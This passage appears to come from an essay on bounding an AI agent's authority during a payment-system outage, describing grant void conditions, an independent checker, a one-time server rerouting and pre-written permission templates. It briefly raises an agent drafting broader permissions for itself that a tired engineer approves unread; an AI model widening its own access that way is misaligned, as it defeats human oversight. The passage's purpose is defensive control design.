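Each condition that voids the grant matches an assumption the engineer made when writing it. The plan depends on the store refilling, for instance, because servers that can't find card details there will flood the card network with requests again. If the store doesn't refill, the agent's permission should end even if the agent has followed every instruction. The separate program that pages the engineer should also check the conditions.

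The program may send customers back to servers 10–12 only once, to avoid the kind of repeated automatic repair that disrupted the healthcare platform. This is fairly safe because those servers have served all the customers for over an hour. If nobody answers the page, the outage has no active commander, but payments should keep working until the morning traffic arrives.

An engineer who wants to go back to bed won't write all this from scratch. The agent can fill in the state and the list of changes, and the team can prepare in advance the permissions and void conditions for common repairs. The engineer then adds the reasons and removes any permission that seems too broad. The agent shouldn't draft new permissions for itself, because a tired engineer might approve them without reading them.
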